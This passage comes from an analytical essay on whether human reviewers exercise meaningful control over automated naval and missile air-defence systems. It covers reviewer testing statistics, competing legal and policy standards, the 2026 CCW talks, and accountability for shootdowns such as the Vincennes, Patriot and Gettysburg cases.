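| Typical decision time | 24 seconds | 15 seconds |

The warned reviewers approved three times as many wrong engagements, but they also rejected fewer correct ones and misread the altitude no more often. Their sensitivity, d′, fell from 2.56 to 2.28, which could easily be chance with these numbers. They seem to have lowered their threshold and decided sooner. Whether they lowered it too far depends on how reliable the warning was. If they had reported 20 false descents instead of three, the warning would have changed what they read or remembered, and a better altitude display would be more likely to help than instruction about thresholds.

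The five attackers labelled harmless show whether a reviewer ever challenges a reassuring label.

One of Cohen and colleagues' practice scenarios is close to such a test. Iranian F-4s approach the ship quickly, and most trainees hold fire. Later, an Iranian boat fires on the ship and a similar group of F-4s approaches. This time most trainees engage, although the rules of engagement apply in the same way. The researchers regard this as sensible because the boat's attack is evidence of Iran's intentions, and they are probably right. But the Vincennes crew also fought boats before an aircraft approached, and that aircraft was an airliner. A tester could replace the second group of F-4s with an airliner running behind schedule and see how many trainees notice.

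### How many trials are enough

Suppose a crew makes no wrong approvals in 30 trials. If its true rate of wrong approvals is p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would produce such a clean run only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

| Trials without a wrong approval | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
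| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A good shortcut is to divide three by the number of trials. If the crew makes one wrong approval, it needs about 475 trials to support the same 1% claim, or about 630 if it makes two.

In the earlier example of Gulf traffic, the system wrongly labelled three or four airliners a week as hostile. A reviewer who approved 10% of those labels would authorise firing on an airliner about every three weeks. At 1%, this would happen about every 28 weeks, which is still far too often. Thirty trials without an error are barely enough to rule out a 10% rate, and too few to show that the rate is as low as 1%.

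A strict test will also fail good crews. A crew whose true error rate is 0.5%, half the standard's limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 trials without a mistake. The navy should therefore decide beforehand how many mistakes it will allow and run enough trials to match.

These calculations assume that the trials are independent, and ten trials from one reviewer are not, because a careless reviewer tends to be careless every time. A standard correction is:

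effective trials = trials / (1 + (trials per reviewer − 1) × correlation)

If 30 reviewers each complete ten trials, and results from the same reviewer have a modest correlation of 0.1, the 300 trials provide about as much evidence as 158 independent ones. A record with no errors then supports a claim that the error rate is below 1.9%, rather than below 1%. Using the same ten tracks for every reviewer weakens the evidence further, because all ten may happen to be easy.

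Full crews produce trials slowly. At three critical events per half-hour scenario, one crew would need 50 hours in a simulator to reach 300 trials. *Using Tactical Decision Games* (2025) reports a similar problem with military exercises in general, which take so much time and effort that individuals get few repetitions. It recommends short decision games, which the Prussian general Helmuth von Moltke used when visiting military academies. A game with one track and one decision could supply hundreds of trials with little time and effort. It would leave out the voice circuits and the shouting, so a navy would still need some trials with whole crews.

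### What such a test misses

Reviewers know they are being tested, so they will expect some wrong labels, which makes them more careful than usual. They also know that nobody will die, which may make them less careful. It is hard to say which effect is larger, so the measured rate could be too high or too low.

The rarity of wrong hostile labels is harder to reproduce. One comes up about every seven minutes in the 200-track session, but in the Gulf example one would come up every two days, after long stretches in which checking found no errors. A simulator could run at a more realistic pace, but at two wrong labels a day, one crew would take 150 days to encounter 300 of them.

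Airports train and test screeners by projecting false images of weapons into the X-rays of real luggage during ordinary shifts. Doing the same with false tracks on a warship would be dangerous, because somebody might launch a real missile at one, and a crew that had seen many of them might mistake a real attack for another drill. Spare consoles with no connection to the weapons would be safer.

Testers can also plant only the kinds of error they already know about. A collection of the system's past mistakes would not have included the IFF fault on the Gettysburg before someone found it, and an enemy will look for unrecorded ways to fool the system. The results apply only to the version of the software that was tested. An update may remove the errors that reviewers have learned to catch and introduce others, so the navy would have to collect the new version's mistakes and test the reviewers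 again.

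## Judging whether human control is meaningful

Suppose a navy runs such tests and finds that its reviewers reject 90% of the wrong hostile labels after a routine briefing and 70% after a warning. More testing won't settle whether this counts as human control over the weapon, because people disagree about what the human should contribute. Some want a person to decide on every target. Others think it is enough for a commander to have decided hours earlier where the system may fire, and at what.

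### Four standards

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British campaign group that used it in a 2013 report on UK weapons. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) credits the phrase to the group in one passage and to the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven in another, but the philosophers' paper appeared five years after the report. Article 36 wanted people to control each individual attack. It wanted the operator to know enough about the target area and about why the system suggested the object, a person to take a positive action to start the attack, and the people involved to answer for the result. Veto mode fails this standard because it doesn't require a positive action to start the attack.

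Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven derived two conditions for control over a machine from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. In that theory, people are responsible for an action if it came from a decision process that is their own and responds to reasons. The tracking condition requires the machine's behaviour to respond to the relevant facts and to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it. The tracing condition requires at least one person in the chain of design and use to understand what the machine can do and accept moral responsibility for its effects. The Patriot computer that labelled the Tornado a missile failed the tracking condition, because its criteria did not respond to the coalition's reason to spare an allied jet.

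The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, would restrict the weapon as well as its operator. The ICRC (2021) called for a ban on autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or target people. It would allow others if their targets, area and duration of use are limited and a person supervises them and can switch them off in time. The ICRC (2026) has since said that it does not aim to ban all autonomous weapons.

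The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asked states to allow such weapons to attack only "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks and warships. A missile is always a military object, whereas a bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be an ordinary bus again by the time a weapon finds it. This limit would permit most defence against missiles, but its protection depends on how well the system identifies targets. It would not have saved the Tornado, because the crew that shot it down believed they were firing at a missile.

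The American standard comes from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials have explained that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation, and that a commander can exercise judgment when deciding to use a system, without approving each target. Under the 2023 text, a supervised system that defends a crewed ship against sudden or massed attacks is exempt from the special senior review that other new autonomous weapons need. The Pentagon can change the directive without a vote in Congress, so an assessor should check for later amendments.

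According to Liu and Xu, the United States criticises "meaningful human control" as subjective and ambiguous. It is, but "appropriate" is hardly more precise.

### The last seconds before firing

Imagine a system in veto mode that fires on a mislabelled track while the reviewer is looking at another one. The four standards give different verdicts:

| Standard | What a person must do in the last seconds | Was this human control? |
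|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Know why the system chose this target, and act to start the attack | No |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Nothing in particular, if the system responds to the right reasons and someone who understands it accepts responsibility | Doubtful, because the system attacked something its users had reason to spare |
| ICRC | Supervise, and be able to stop the attack in time | Doubtful, because she could not watch both tracks |
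| US directive | Nothing in particular, if a commander used appropriate judgment beforehand | Possibly |

Article 36's standard is the clearest and the hardest to meet. If six missiles arrive together and a reviewer has 23 seconds, she cannot learn why the system chose each of them. The American standard is easy to meet on a ship under missile attack, but people can also easily claim to have met it, since nobody watching the console can tell whether the earlier judgment was good.

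Liu and Xu cite a more practical definition by Boardman and Butcher (2019), in which people must be able to make informed choices in time to influence what the system does. A tester can measure how well informed a reviewer is and how much time she has to decide.

### Where the rules stand in December 2026

No treaty defines human control over weapons. States have discussed one for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose 128 parties decide by consensus. On 4 September 2026, after three years of work, the convention's group of experts adopted a report listing elements for a possible instrument. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised them at a preparatory meeting the following week, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. They include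 a description of what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, a requirement for "control and human judgment", measures to reduce risk throughout a system's life, and measures on accountability. The report left open whether any of the elements would become binding.

The description could cover much of today's air defence. A United Nations transcript from the end of the September session records in den Bosch explaining that it depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. It includes a system that chooses its own targets within a category. On that reading, Aegis and Patriot would seem to count even when their crews approve every shot, since both can also engage automatically.

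The wording on control changed during the talks. The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), in its December 2025 draft, used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted "human" attached to both nouns, but in the later phrase it qualifies only "judgment", which is closer to the American wording. According to another United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the earlier version but accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists on its page for the session a side event that campaigners held that week, whose title referred to the retreat from "meaningful".

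The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the session on 3 September, records in den Bosch saying that understanding is difficult to ensure, so he had amended one paragraph to require only that people can understand. This change matters more to a reviewer than the previous one, because an engineer with a week may be able to understand a system that an officer with 23 seconds cannot.

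Some supporters of a treaty thought the final list was too weak. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. Panama said the list lacked practical guidance on how to apply human judgment and control. Human Rights Watch had asked states to keep a safeguard allowing only humans to change a system's targets and mission parameters, but France later said that limits on such changes were among the things still missing.

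The review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. According to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), the parties agreed to further talks to develop new rules within two years but again left open whether the rules would be binding. Around 100 countries had wanted binding rules. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave a similar count halfway through the conference. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. Some observers and former officers now want states to consider a process outside the convention, where no single country could block it.

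Among the opponents, Russia argued in September that humanitarian law already applies in full, that autonomous weapons could reduce harm, and that each state should choose its own methods of control. Turkey said that the references to control set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. India worried about stigmatising new technology and pointed out that states face different threats. The United States asked for a mandate of several years to work out how existing law applies, with states voluntarily sharing their practice.

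Austria replied that a lack of common rules would lead to many national interpretations, and that another round of discussion would not resolve the remaining disputes. Switzerland wanted a binding instrument but was open to combining it with non-binding parts.

The two sides partly agree about missile defence on warships. The ICRC does not want to ban it, and Russia accepts that some human control is necessary. They disagree mainly about who decides whether the control was good enough. If each state judges its own practice, a navy can call almost any arrangement appropriate. But a treaty that the United States, Russia and Israel did not join would not bind some of the most experienced users of these weapons.

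### Verification, precautions and honest mistakes

The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) already requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. They must call the attack off if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including military ones. For operations at sea or in the air, the protocol uses a slightly milder phrase, "all reasonable precautions". The United States has not joined the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. In a submission to the UN Secretary-General, the ICRC quotes the CCW experts' 2023 agreement that states need control over autonomous weapons to comply with these principles.

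In the earlier example of a climbing track, the reviewer had more than two minutes left, so repeating a ten-second query was feasible. It would not have been with three seconds left. Feasibility therefore depends partly on people who were not present, such as those who designed the console or decided how many reviewers to put on watch. A navy that leaves the altitude trend off the screen should not be able to argue afterwards that its crew had no time to work it out. The duty covers those who plan an attack as well as those who decide on it, but it is less certain whether it also covers the people who bought the equipment.

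These duties protect civilians, but the Patriot and Gettysburg crews shot at their own side's military aircraft, so those cases fall mainly under military discipline and safety rules. They are still relevant evidence for the law on civilians, because a system that mistakes a landing fighter for a missile may also mistake an airliner for one.

Criminal law, at least, treats honest mistakes leniently. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of devastating northern Norway without military necessity. He had feared a Soviet pursuit that did not come, and the tribunal judged him on the situation as it had appeared to him. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, a mistake of fact excuses someone if it removes the intent or knowledge that the crime requires. An officer who believes that an airliner is a fighter does not intend to attack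 civilians. Lawyers disagree about how far recklessness changes this, and about whether a state is responsible for a mistake that was honest but unreasonable. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to families of those killed on Flight 655, but did not admit liability.

Expectancy bias makes it difficult to judge whether human control was meaningful, because it produces sincere false beliefs. Sincerity alone should not excuse an error, since the crew with the strongest preconception would then have the best excuse. A fairer test is whether a competent officer with the same screen, reports and time could reasonably have believed the same thing. By that test, Captain Rogers's belief that the aircraft was descending is easier to defend than that of his air adviser, who had the correct altitude in front of him.

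A policing case shows how an inquiry could divide responsibility between a reviewer who approved a wrong label and the organisation that gave it to her. In March 1988 British soldiers in Gibraltar shot dead three members of the IRA. The soldiers' superiors had told them that the three had planted a car bomb and could set it off by remote control, but the three carried no weapons or detonator. In *McCann v United Kingdom* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the soldiers had honestly believed what they were told, for good reasons. By ten votes to nine, it still held that Britain had violated the right to life, because of how the authorities had planned and controlled the operation. The ruling does not govern naval combat, but the same reasoning would let an inquiry clear the reviewer and still condemn the organisation.

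### Has air defence already made the reviewer a formality?

In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts argue that the problem is much older than the current debate, and that decades of automation in air defence have reduced the operator's part in specific decisions almost to a formality. Operators often don't understand how the system reached its result, lack a good picture of the situation, and have too little time to deliberate. States have accepted this without much public discussion, so it has become a standard in practice. If diplomats define adequate control by what militaries already do, they will approve an arrangement that has repeatedly failed.

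Their description fits the Tornado case well, since the crew had no independent check on the computer and little training in questioning it. It fits the Vincennes less well, because Rogers did hold his fire once and the ship's computer had not recommended an attack. The public record also underrepresents officers who correctly refuse a shot, because those decisions rarely lead to an investigation.

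One reply is that automatic defences save lives. In January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx gun against a Houthi missile that had come within about a mile. A missile travelling at the speed in the earlier example would cover that distance in six seconds. A rule requiring a person to study the target first would probably have deprived the ship of its last defence. The argument does not apply to an aircraft five minutes away.

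Larry Lewis, an analyst at CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy, studied civilian casualties and friendly fire in recent American wars. In *Redefining Human Control* (2018), he argues that having a person at the trigger doesn't guarantee that the right target is hit, because people misidentify targets too. Before anyone decides to fire, others gather intelligence, plan the operation and set limits on place, time and target, and each of those steps is a chance to prevent a mistake. Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS’ work* describes the chair's summary of an earlier round of the UN talks, in which the commander also exercises judgement partly through constraints.

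The Patriot history supports Lewis, since someone could have narrowed the computer's criteria for hostile missiles before the war, without time pressure. But early control depends on the situation staying as the planners expected, and on the Gettysburg it did not. Limits set in advance may also weaken over time. The ICRC (2026) warns of a trend towards looser constraints on where militaries use such weapons and against what.

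Lewis is right that the reviewer should not be the only safeguard. Bode and Watts are also right that militaries should not count her as a safeguard unless she can stop an attack.

### Five questions for an assessor

Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe, so an assessor should look at what the reviewer changes. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, which covers AI agents in office work and programming, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that having an overseer does not make oversight reliable, and that rules listing what overseers must do seldom consider whether they can do it at each decision. Evidence from warships and missile batteries suggests the same is true of air defence, although that setting is very different from office software.

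1. Did the reviewer have independent evidence? The assessor can list the inputs behind the machine's label and the inputs on her screen, then cross out whatever appears on both lists. If nothing is left, she can only repeat the machine's judgement.
2. Did she have enough time? The console's log should show when she first saw the track, what else she was handling, and when the last useful moment to decide passed. The busiest ten minutes of an exercise are a better guide than the average.
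3. Did she know what was not working? The assessor can ask her during a watch which sensors she would distrust, then compare her answer with the maintenance record.
4. Could she really refuse? She needs the authority, a button that works, and a system that will not fire anyway when she hesitates. It is also worth finding out what happened to the last person who said no.
5. Has she caught wrong recommendations? This needs figures from tests or from service, for right labels as well as wrong ones.

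The fifth question comes close to applying the philosophers' tracking condition to the reviewer herself, because it checks whether her answer depends on the facts. Three invented reviewers show why both figures matter:

| Reviewer | Wrong hostile labels refused | Right hostile labels refused | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 3% | 2% | 1 point |
| Erik | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Fay | 85% | 5% | 80 points |

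Dana approves almost every hostile label, Erik approves half, and only Fay's decisions depend much on whether the label is right. If 90 of every 100 hostile labels are right, Erik refuses 50 of the 100 and Fay about 13, so an assessor who counted only refusals would think Erik more independent than Fay.

A poor reviewer can also make the system worse. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which training reinforces bad oversight. If a navy retrained its system on Dana's decisions, nearly all of the system's wrong labels would enter the training data as correct examples.

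Applied to the earlier cases, the questions give these answers:

| | Vincennes (captain) | Patriot and the Tornado | Patriot and the F/A-18 | Gettysburg (captain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evidence? | Partly. He could have called up the altitude himself, but the reports he heard may have repeated one another | No. The IFF check repeated one of the computer's criteria | Very little. The radars were of the same design | Unknown. Investigators found data that pointed to friendly aircraft, but not necessarily data he saw |
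| Enough time? | Disputed. He knew of the track for 3 minutes 40 seconds, but Crist put his real window at under a minute | Probably not. They had about a minute, and a longer wait would probably have corrected the label | Unknown | Unknown for him. Investigators thought people across the group had enough |
| Knowledge of faults? | No. Nothing alerted the crew that the track's number had changed | No for the jet's transponder. Unknown whether the crew considered their own missing codes | Unknown. Some Patriot operators had seen false missile tracks | Partly. The IFF had failed for weeks, but the watch did not know it was failing that night |
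| Power to refuse? | Yes. He held fire once | Yes, though the crew thought they were the target | Disputed. By one account nobody meant to fire | Yes |
| Record of catching errors? | Unknown | Unknown. Training had neglected false alarms | Unknown | Unknown |

In three of the four cases, a person clearly had the power to refuse, which is the easiest condition to write into a rule. A law that only required human approval would have changed nothing in those three. The reviewers' bigger problem was a shortage of independent evidence and of knowledge about the systems' faults, and a rule about who gives approval does not supply either.

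All four cases are disasters, so the table cannot show that these weaknesses caused them. Crews who shot down real missiles may have had just as little independent evidence and been lucky that the label was right. A navy would have to ask the same questions about ordinary engagements and exercises to find out whether the answers predict disasters.

The assessor should not add the answers up into a score, because review is still a formality if the reviewer has plenty of time and full authority but no independent evidence. When a missile leaves the reviewer 23 seconds, the assessor may find that the reviewer does not control the shot. The assessor should then put the same questions to the commander who authorised automatic fire. Did he have evidence about the traffic in the area that did not come from the system's makers? Did he know which sensors were down, and could he have refused to switch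 the system on?

### When the reviewer was set up to fail

After an accident, a human reviewer can become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, whereas the operator protects the system and the people who built it by taking the blame for a failure over which she had little control. Elish's examples include the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Gaube and colleagues describe the same danger in badly designed oversight, which gives people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm".

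The Gettysburg case is the closest match among the cases here, because investigators mainly blamed the captain for a shootdown in which faulty equipment played a part. The match is imperfect because he could have refused to fire and the fleet commander accepted some of the blame.

In the older cases, however, the Pentagon disciplined nobody for the loss of Flight 655, and US Central Command found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado. Leniency towards an operator is often right, but if the inquiry then goes no further, nobody is held responsible for the deaths of the 290 people on the airliner. An organisation can avoid responsibility by excusing the reviewer without investigating further, as well as by blaming her.

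If people take Elish's idea too far, reviewers have less reason to check, because they know they can always blame the design. A reviewer should answer for what she could have done with the evidence and time she had. If her screen showed a steady climb and she approved the shot without looking, even though she had two minutes left, the error is largely hers. If the screen showed "unknown" because of a broken receiver that nobody had told her about, the people who knew of the fault, or should have known, are mostly responsible.

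Before anything goes wrong, a navy could name, for each system, the officer who vouches for the reviewer's independent evidence, the one who sets her workload, and the one who must tell her about faults. This would partly meet the tracing condition, which requires someone who understands the system and accepts responsibility for it. If no officer will take responsibility for the reviewer's evidence or the time she has, the navy should stop describing her as the safeguard.
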